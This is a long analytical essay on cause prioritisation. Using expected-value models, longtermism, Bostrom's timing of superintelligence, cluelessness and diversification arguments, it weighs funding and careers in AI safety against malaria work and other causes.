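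AI safety research is still small compared with AI development. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Gan also cites a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2024) that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The same group estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Anthropic's spending on computing nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. A company that keeps safety at 6% of its research during such growth spends much more on safety, but no more relative to its other research.

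### Moving people

A foundation can easily move $10 million from one field to another, but a scientist's skills don't transfer so easily. Suppose a biologist who develops malaria vaccines would be only a third as productive as a typical AI safety researcher if she switched fields. She would do more good by switching only if a typical safety researcher's work were more than three times as valuable as her vaccine work.

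Retraining makes switching fields harder to justify. Suppose a biologist has twenty years left to work and needs two of them to learn AI safety. If she is then a third as productive as a typical safety researcher, her remaining eighteen years would yield the equivalent of six years of AI safety work, in exchange for twenty years of biology. She also risks not being hired.

| The biologist's situation | How many times as valuable AI safety work has to be |
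|---|---|
| Equally productive in both fields | 1 |
| A third as productive in AI safety | 3 |
| Also needs two years of retraining | 3.3 |
| Also has only an even chance of a post, and returns to biology if she fails | 3.7 |
| The same, but leaves research altogether if she fails | 6.7 |

The last two rows show how much it helps to be able to return to the old job. If her university held her job open for two years, that would nearly halve the advantage AI safety needs to justify the move.

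AI can lower or raise the figures in the table. If advances in AI halve the value of her vaccine work (k = 0.5), every figure halves. But if AI might soon end her usefulness in either field, two years of retraining take up a larger share of the time she has left. If the median arrival of such AI is 6 years away, the third row rises from 3.3 to 3.8.

A good candidate still needs a job and someone to learn from. If supervising her takes a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, her net contribution falls from a third of a typical researcher's to less than a quarter, and the threshold in the second row rises from 3 to 4.3 until she can work alone. If the job would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, she adds only the difference between them. When a field has many more qualified applicants than jobs, another applicant adds very little, however important the field is. Funding new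 jobs would then do more good than persuading people to switch fields.

The supply of mentors also limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose that one in five of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count can supervise, and that each takes on two newcomers a year. The field could then add 440 people a year, or 40% of its present size. If AI safety ought to be ten times as large as it is now, getting there at that growth rate would take about seven years, however many biologists volunteered. Under short timelines, much of that growth would come too late, so experienced researchers may do more good by teaching now than by continuing their own work.

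Computing power can be as scarce as mentors, and hiring the biologist achieves little if she doesn't have enough of it to run her experiments. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for chips as well as for money and skilled researchers.

She might also find work on AI risk that uses the skills she already has. If she moved into screening orders for synthetic DNA, she could be nearly as productive as she is now and need much less retraining, so the move would be justified even if the work were only slightly more valuable than vaccine research. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people should specialise according to what they give up by choosing one job over another. A scientist who is excellent at biology and fairly good at AI safety may have to stay where she is, while a weaker biologist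 with the same talent for AI safety should move, because biology loses less when the weaker one leaves.

The people who would lose the smallest share of their productivity should therefore move first. Take three vaccine researchers who do equally good work now, but who would be a half, a third and a tenth as productive as a typical AI safety researcher if they switched. If AI safety work is five times as valuable as theirs, the first two should switch and the third should stay, even if all three agree about the danger. If AI safety then grows until its work is only two and a half times as valuable, another vaccine researcher like the second should stay too.

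## Whether the argument depends on future generations

The biologist who might leave malaria research for AI safety has so far compared the two fields without deciding whose lives count toward V, the value of the future. AI safety could be worth tens of thousands of times as much as malaria work if V includes everyone who might ever live, but if it includes only people alive today, the two fields are close enough in value that ordinary details decide the choice between them.

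### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. The number could be far higher if minds were simulated. Using estimates that one star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, Bostrom calculated that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives a century.

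Even on the smaller figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up useful technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would waste as much, on average, as a delay of ten million years.

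On this scale, making a discovery sooner adds very little value. The foundation's $10 million might cut AI risk by between one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand. Over a billion years, that is worth as much as bringing the whole future forward by 100 to 10,000 years. A malaria vaccine that arrives five years early is worth far less, unless it also affects whether humanity survives.

### Strong longtermism

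In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) generalised the idea, arguing that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Their argument has three premises. The first is a moral one, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The second is that the future will probably contain a vast number of people. The third is that we can predictably improve their prospects, for instance by preventing extinction or guiding the development of superintelligence.

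The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper starts with a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until Earth becomes uninhabitable. At ten billion lives a century, that gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ once it allows for settling space or creating digital minds.

An earlier version of their paper, quoted in *Against longtermism*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that 10¹⁵ people were still to come. On those assumptions, donating $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives.

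Under the same assumptions, the foundation's $10 million would save an expected 100 million lives if spent on AI safety. If bed nets save a life for every $5,000 (a round figure for illustration), the same money would save 2,000 lives, so AI safety would save 50,000 times as many. Even if the grants were a thousand times less effective than assumed, they would still save 50 times as many lives as bed nets. Strong longtermists can therefore make their case without a precise estimate of how well safety research works. This comparison doesn't settle whether anyone should act on such small probabilities of such large benefits.

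### Thorstad's model

Many longtermists believe both that the risk of extinction is very high and that the future will be enormously long if we get through this century. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that these beliefs are in tension. Ord puts the total existential risk for the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. If every later century is as dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving 38 centuries is below 0.1%. For a 0.1% chance of lasting ten million centuries, which the figure of 10¹⁴ requires, the average risk has to be below one in a million per century.

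Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries, the gain is exactly f × v, where v is the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century, whatever the risk per century, r. If r is 1 in 6, the future is worth five centuries, and making this century completely safe raises that to six. If r is 1%, the value rises from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is the same because a higher r gives safety work more risk to remove but lowers the expected value of the future it protects, and the two effects cancel.

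This changes the foundation's comparison. If the risk starts at 1 in 6, cutting it by one in ten million removes 0.00006% of it. With ten billion lives a century, the gain is 6,000 lives instead of 100 million. AI safety still comes out ahead of the bed nets, but only by three to one, and errors in the estimates could easily account for that gap.

Making later centuries more valuable raises the value of safety work less than one might expect. Let v be the value of this century and r the risk per century. If each century is worth v more than the last, removing all of this century's risk is worth v/r, or six times the value of this century when r is 1 in 6. If value grows with the square of time, removing it is worth 66 times the value of this century at the same r. In both cases, safety work is less valuable if the risk is higher, because humanity is less likely to reach the most valuable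 centuries.

*Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a related error that Thorstad finds in other people's calculations, which is to treat a cut in the risk for one period as a cut in the total risk over humanity's whole future. The figure of 100 million lives contains the same error unless the other centuries are nearly safe.

### The time of perils

To recover the astronomical figure, a longtermist can say that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply and stays low. Thorstad argues that this works only if the fall comes soon and is very large. The table shows both requirements, using his model with a risk of 1 in 6 per century until the fall. Each figure is the value, measured in centuries, of removing all of this century's risk.

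| How long the danger lasts | Risk falls to 1% per century | Risk falls to 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 17 | 1,667 |
| Ten centuries | 4 | 324 |
| Twenty centuries | 1.5 | 53 |
| Forever | 1 | 1 |

Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* on the value of reducing existential risk extends the model to other patterns of risk and growth. According to Clatterbuck, a time of perils followed by rapid (cubic) growth made the future 110 million times as valuable as constant risk with no growth. The choice of pattern could account for nearly all the disagreement about how much AI safety is worth, even between people who agree about AI.

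Some arguments for an eventual fall in risk don't involve AI. If people lived on several planets, humanity would survive an asteroid that hit one of them, although a hostile superintelligence could follow people to the others. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. In the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one contributor noted that Aschenbrenner's result assumes that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast enough. Thorstad concluded that such arguments are too weak to support the right kind of time of perils.

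He limited that conclusion to arguments that leave AI out, and many people who worry about AI would say that AI is the main reason to expect risk to fall. If an aligned superintelligence reduced the other risks, as McAleese suggested, the danger might last decades rather than centuries.

Thorstad responds in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth. AI now speeds up AI research, which is some evidence against his view, but a doubling in the rate of progress at one company is far short of an intelligence explosion. Even a very capable AI might not be enough. Somebody would have to use it to keep the risk below one in a million per century for millions of years, and rival governments with obedient AI systems could instead use them to build new weapons.

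Still, doubting the time of perils isn't enough to remove the astronomical figure from an expected-value calculation. Even if someone gives only a 1% chance to the risk falling to one in a million after this century, removing this century's risk is still worth more than 1,600 centuries. To bring the estimated value of AI safety back near that of the bed nets, that person would need to be almost certain that the risk won't fall that far, or refuse to base the decision on such a small chance.

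If AI ends the time of perils, work to prevent nuclear war also becomes far more valuable, because preventing a war that would kill everyone in 2035 saves the same long future as preventing an AI catastrophe in 2040.

### Counting only existing people

Longtermists usually assume that it is good to create happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so failing to create a person harms no one. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, a case that opens Thorstad's *Guest Post*. Parfit thought killing the last 1% would make a larger difference than killing the first 99%, because it would end human history. On a strict person-affecting view, killing the last 1% adds about 80 million deaths, which is terrible but much less bad than killing the first 99%.

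Some people doubt that adding lives is good. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we could instead improve life for a large population that will exist anyway, according to *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan, 2022). But almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which children they have, as Bostrom noted in 2003. Within a few generations, a policy that improves life will have led to different people being born, so nobody in the far future will be better off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict person-affecting view, that improvement carries no weight either.

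Without future generations, the argument rests on the harm to people now alive. Bostrom assumed that sudden extinction would cut each of their lives short by about 40 years, and judged this harm comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. For eight billion people, the loss would be 320 billion years of life. At the low end of the range for AI projects, the foundation's $10 million would save an expected 32,000 years. The same money spent on bed nets would save 2,000 children, each with 60 years ahead, for a total of 120,000 years. At the high end, the AI project would save an expected 3.2 million years, about 27 times as many as the bed nets.

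So a person-affecting view doesn't make AI risk unimportant. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as all ordinary causes produce in 13 years, and Jones's economic model justifies large spending to reduce the risk even when only present lives count. But without future generations in the calculation, the foundation can no longer ignore how effective its safety grant would be.

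Laura Duffy reached a similar conclusion when she modelled only the next 120 to 180 years, as Clatterbuck reported in her 2024 talk. Bed nets were about as cost-effective as projects that cut existential risk by less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Projects that cut it by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as bed nets, and even the most generous assumptions raised that to only about 100 times.

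Campaigns for cage-free hens were at least as good as the risk projects in every plausible scenario. That result relied on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how intensely hens can suffer compared with people, which many people would reject. With lower estimates, a couple of the risk projects did much better than the hen campaigns.

### Faster cures or safer AI

Bostrom also noticed in 2003 that a person-affecting view gives people a reason to hurry, because someone alive today can benefit from a cure for ageing only if it arrives before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

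His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy whenever:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

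But people don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. In the next model, safety research reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. These are the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the chance of disaster | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
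| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but Bostrom's own formula gives 31.)

The case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year shows why the delays are short. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the loss is also about two points and offsets the gain almost from the start.

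The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die later, when they are old. With a death rate of 0.8 to 0.9% in Bostrom's formula, the best delay in this case rises from eight months to about ten years.

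Bostrom adds complications such as discounting the future and giving less weight to very long lives, and finds that modest delays remain best in most cases. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. Researchers would learn most during the pause because they could test the actual system. He doesn't think his analysis supports any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

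### Who gains from speed

An average delay hides a conflict between patients and everyone else. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with an average of five years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with an average of 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years, by which time the first person would have a 92% chance of having died. The real gap between their preferred delays is probably wider, because a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade and so loses little by waiting.

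Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should favour an earlier launch, since people who are ill, old or poor have less to lose. The opposite view is that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young should not bear a large risk to extend the lives of the old. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now because old age usually brings illness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

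Somebody who counts all future generations would wait much longer than either group. In Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the danger by no more than the risk of some other existential catastrophe during that year. Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential risks over the next hundred years, less his 1 in 10 for AI, leaves about 0.07 percentage points a year for the others. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 32 years. (This assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers.)

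Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not always reduce the total risk, because they might respond to the extra safety by launching sooner.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom left out future generations, which Bostrom himself had done so much to make people think about. He also thinks Bostrom misrepresents what living people want. Häggström expects that most people would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

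Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. One critic imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. On a view that counts only the well-being of existing people, little would be wrong with this, but almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. A defender of Bostrom replied that people act as if they care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Both can be right, since people may care less about the future than longtermists want but still enough to reject a large risk of ending it.

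Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But one commenter expected people to quote the surgery comparison without its conditions, as a general argument for speed, and that seems likely.

Another critic objected that if launching AI were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise slightly, but only a monster would accept the deal. Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits are distributed. The same critic claimed that repeating the timing model's calculation could lead to a three-year delay every time, because each calculation would count only the people then alive. That is wrong as long as safety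 research keeps making progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay is 9.4 years today and 6.4 years if recalculated three years later.

Ordinary medical research could make the conflict less severe. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people alive today could expect to see it. A biologist working on ageing could therefore help AI safety by reducing how much people alive today would lose by waiting. A malaria vaccine would help much less, since malaria causes only about 1% of the world's deaths.

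## Objections from uncertainty, and the case for spreading resources

If V includes everyone who might ever live, an AI project that will almost certainly achieve nothing can still be worth more than bed nets. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a nearly certain benefit.

### Minute chances of enormous value

Clatterbuck pointed out in her 2024 talk that halving the chance of a benefit while doubling its size leaves the expected value unchanged. Because this can be repeated indefinitely, someone who goes by expected value must accept any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. In the best-known example, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow with astronomical riches. If the mugger promises enough, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value, even though the mugger is almost certainly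 lying.

The foundation's $10 million would save about 2,000 children if it bought bed nets. To save as many lives in expectation, an AI project of the same price needs the following chance of preventing a catastrophe:

| Lives at stake | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 1 in 4 million |
| 10¹⁴ (a cautious estimate of future lives) | 1 in 50 billion |
| 10²⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's minimum) | 1 in 500 million trillion |

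Accepting the top row isn't fanatical. An American has roughly a one in 4 million chance of dying on a twenty-mile drive, and wearing a seat belt still makes sense. That figure is also within the range given earlier for what $10 million of AI work achieves. But accepting the bottom row implies that we should let 2,000 children die to fund a project with almost no chance of working.

A 5% or 10% risk of catastrophe isn't minute, so the fanaticism objection gives society no reason to ignore AI. But one grant's effect on that risk may be minute, and so may the chance that the future is as large as assumed in the bottom row.

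Small chances can add up. At the low end of that range, one in ten million, a thousand such grants would together have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every donor ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would make any of those grants, but a single donor with $10 billion would make them all, because their combined chance is above the cutoff. Voters face the same problem, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. Combining grants doesn't reduce uncertainty about the size of the future, because if humanity was never going to settle the galaxy, all thousand grants lose that part of their value.

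Refusing fanatical bets also causes problems. Suppose someone is always willing to give up a thousandth of their chance of a benefit to make the benefit a thousand times larger. Each trade seems sensible, but after 14,000 of them they have exchanged a certain benefit for a less than one in a million chance of a far larger one. To avoid this, they have to refuse a trade at some point that looks no worse than the one before. The foundation can mostly avoid the problem by counting only people alive today, because AI work can then compete with bed nets at probabilities that people act on every day.

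### Aversion to risk

A donor can also reject expected value without ignoring small chances. Clatterbuck described three kinds of risk aversion, which lead to different choices:

- People who want to avoid the worst outcomes give them extra weight, so they favour work against extinction even more than expected value does.
- People who want to make a difference hate to waste money or do harm, so they prefer bed nets.
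- People who dislike unknown probabilities also prefer bed nets, whose effects researchers have measured.

The project in Duffy's scenario has an 11% chance of lowering existential risk, a 9% chance of raising it and an 80% chance of having no effect. Someone who wants to make a difference will dislike those odds. The 9% chance should also worry anyone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, because their money might make those outcomes more likely.

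These attitudes also affect the choice between projects against catastrophe. Masks and air filters are useful in ordinary epidemics and could hardly cause a worse one, whereas scientists who search for dangerous viruses may find one that malicious people later obtain. For AI, Clatterbuck suggested that governance and safety testing look fairly safe, a pause is riskier because it could let worse actors get ahead, and developing new abilities for AI agents looks bad to most risk-averse people. She warned that this part was speculative.

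Animal welfare did well under all three attitudes, because campaigns have a good chance of helping a very large number of animals. A donor undecided between AI and malaria might therefore fund campaigns for hens instead, if they accept Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer.

Clatterbuck said the research had made her more averse to unknown probabilities. Much of the estimated value of work on existential risk depends on whether its chance of success is one in a hundred thousand, one in a million or one in a billion, and she had no information to determine which.

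### Whether anyone knows what helps

Cluelessness is a more serious worry, which is that nobody knows whether an AI project does good or harm in the long run.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects which children they conceive, and one of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. Such unforeseen effects almost certainly won't cancel out in reality, and they may be far larger than the benefit to the old lady. But not helping her is just as likely to lead to a dictator, so the unforeseen effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

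Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to think that one option would have systematically better unforeseen effects, reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them up. Greaves's example is bed nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign money for health care may also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own governments. Charity evaluators count the lives saved, but these other effects could be larger. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.)

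AI safety has the same problem. Research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems might prevent a takeover, or it might make companies complacent and draw people away from more useful work. Even a successful project could turn out badly, because it keeps humans in charge and some humans have frightening values.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a radical conclusion. He argues that people who care equally about everyone, however distant in space or time, cannot say which of two strategies has better consequences. The problem is unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of many of the ways the future could go and can describe the others only roughly. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, could mean many futures of very different value. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

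1. To prefer an action for its total consequences, people need a reason to think it would have the higher expected value if they could add up all of those consequences.
2. They have no such reason if they understand the consequences too roughly.
3. When the consequences include the whole future, they always understand them too roughly.

Suppose an AI project could cut the risk by as much as 8 in a million or raise it by as much as 3 in a million, depending on which reasonable assumptions we make. Someone whose best guess is a cut of 2 in a million would fund it. DiGiovanni thinks choosing one number from the range is arbitrary, and that a range with both good and bad effects doesn't settle whether to fund the project.

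Some critics say that the unknown effects should cancel out, as they do in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni replies that people learn something about the other effects when they discover a new one, so there is no reason to expect an exact balance. Others think a best guess only needs to be slightly better than chance. He replies that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about the whole future are even that good, and that it is unclear how to weigh the weak evidence in their favour against the reasons to distrust them.

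The argument may also prove too much. A commenter in the discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* noted that similar reasoning seems to apply to self-interest, yet he still would not walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni answers that people understand traffic and have crossed many roads, while nobody has comparable experience of improving the whole future. This is a good answer for crossing roads, but Greaves points out that people also face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to have children, as do governments when they decide whether to go to war. In such cases most people accept that they must rely on judgement. She leaves open whether donors should do the same.

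If cluelessness about the far future defeats the long-term case for AI safety, it defeats that case for every other field too. The near-term benefits remain, since bed nets still save children, better farms help the hens living on them, and limits on biological materials may prevent an epidemic. The case for a proof in pure mathematics weakens the most, because the proof may have no practical use for centuries.

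DiGiovanni says that people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably prioritise near-term causes. Those could include AI safety, because a catastrophe in 2032 would kill people who are alive now. The comparison with bed nets then depends on how likely AI safety work is to backfire. If we count only existing people, the AI grant would save between 32,000 and 3.2 million years of life, and bed nets would save 120,000. If Duffy's probabilities are right and harmful effects are half as large as helpful ones, the range for the AI grant drops to between about 2,000 and 208,000 years. Bed nets then look better unless the true figure for the grant is above 120,000 years.

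DiGiovanni thinks people can still be guided by compassion or honesty, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. A foundation that accepted his whole argument could still fund the vaccine out of compassion for children with malaria, but it couldn't claim to know that this makes the future better overall.

### Reasons to spread the money

Uncertainty about which field is best does not by itself justify giving a little to each, as some donors do. A donor who can't tell whether AI safety is better than bed nets also can't tell whether splitting money between them is better than funding only one. In the discussion of *How does diversification follow?*, an essay about DiGiovanni's argument, one reader chose short-term work instead of diversifying, except where the effects of an action are unusually predictable.

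People who take a portfolio approach choose a mix of projects instead of looking for the single best one. Under worldview diversification, an approach associated with Coefficient Giving, a funder divides its budget between different sets of values and beliefs that it finds plausible. It then spends each share on whatever is best by that worldview's standards.

Investors diversify because losing all their savings would hurt them more than doubling them would help. This reason doesn't apply to saving lives, because the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. If a donor is unsure which of two charities saves more lives, splitting the money makes a disappointing result less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected number of lives saved.

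Uncertainty also isn't a reason to divide the money equally, because each share depends on how the fields are counted. If a foundation counts AI safety, malaria, hen welfare and mathematics as four fields, AI gets a quarter of the money. If it splits AI safety into alignment and AI policy, AI gets two-fifths. Greaves describes a similar puzzle about a book of unknown colour. Someone who considers only red and not red might put the chance of red at a half, but someone who lists ten colours might put it at a tenth.

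Falling returns are a much better reason to spread money, but only for donors large enough to affect a field. Suppose two fields each have $50 million, and the next dollar does 3 units of good in one and 2 in the other. If returns fall in proportion as funding grows, the result depends on how much the donor has to give:

| | $10,000 donor | $10 million donor | $200 million donor |
|---|---|---|---|
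| Everything to the better field | 30,000 | 27.3 million | 241 million |
| 65% to the better field | 26,500 | 25.1 million | 280 million |
| Half to each | 25,000 | 23.8 million | 275 million |

The $10,000 donor loses a sixth of the possible good by splitting the money equally, but the $200 million donor loses more by giving it all to one field. In this example, money does more good in the better field for the first $25 million, so even our $10 million foundation should give everything to it.

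The proponent who thought 19 in 20 longtermists should work on AI rejects the portfolio approach because he or she thinks AI's lead is large enough to last even as returns fall. That could be right. If the first field in this example had a thousandfold lead, it would stay ahead until its funding had grown from $50 million to $50 billion. With a lead of only 1.5 to 1, it stays ahead only until its funding reaches $75 million.

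Moral uncertainty is another good reason to diversify. Suppose a funder gives a 1% chance to a moral view on which AI work is a billion times as valuable as anything else. In a single expected-value calculation, the whole budget would go to AI work. But it isn't clear that the units of different moral theories can be compared, any more than a film's score out of ten can be compared with a restaurant's. Worldview diversification instead limits fanaticism by giving each view a share of the budget that matches its plausibility, which is 1% for this view.

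The drawbacks of dividing a budget this way are that the shares are partly a matter of taste and that the parts could work against each other. One part might fund work to speed up AI to help people who are ill today, while another funds work to slow it down. Small donors have less need to divide their money, because other people with different values are already funding other fields.

Expertise can also be worth preserving. Suppose it costs $1 million to keep a small malaria team together and $6 million to rebuild it later. If the chance of needing the team again is above one in six, keeping it is cheaper on average. This could justify a small grant to malaria research from a foundation that thinks AI safety is a better use of money, but it doesn't justify an equal split between the two.

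### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Supporters of the distraction objection say that talk of an AI catastrophe makes people neglect harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

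In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

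The existential headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

| | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

(*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The ability ratings in the middle column are from February and the others are from May.)

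Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction objection, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such fall. Its result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about immediate harms, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. People could also rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and support for AI policies in some of the experiments, but they didn't measure donations or career choices. Their main results also don't show whether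 fear of AI draws attention away from malaria. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

There is a little evidence that funding for work on AI's present harms grew as extinction risk got more attention. In August 2023, a few months after extinction risk had become front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But interest in all kinds of AI was growing quickly, so groups working on present harms might have received even more without the talk of extinction.

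Present harms may be better at holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out what works.

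When the foundation compares vaccines with AI safety, it already counts what vaccines would lose if it moved its $10 million, as it would in any choice between projects. Distraction is a separate problem only if people move money or change careers because a subject is in the news, without making that comparison.

### Bias on both sides

Many people who argue for giving AI more resources work on AI, and many opponents work in fields that would lose money. Some have jobs at stake, and others would have to admit that they chose the wrong career.

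A person's job affects how much weight an outsider should give their agreement, though it doesn't prove bias, since many AI safety researchers entered the field because the argument had already convinced them. Suppose AI researchers would endorse the argument 90% of the time if it were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't. An outsider who was 50% confident in the argument should become 60% confident after hearing one of them endorse it. If malaria researchers would endorse it only 30% of the time if it were sound and 5% if it weren't, a malaria researcher's endorsement should instead raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 86%.

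Hoes and Gilardi's result is a little more convincing because Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. As *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out, any bias she had was probably against that result.

Bias matters much more for numbers that rest on judgement than for reasoning that readers can check, such as whether a discount of 1 − p follows from its assumptions. The most important of these numbers is how much risk a grant removes. The usual range comes from existential-risk researchers, who have an incentive to believe that their field's projects work. If they are ten times too optimistic, bed nets save more years of life than the AI grant across the whole range that allows for the grant backfiring.

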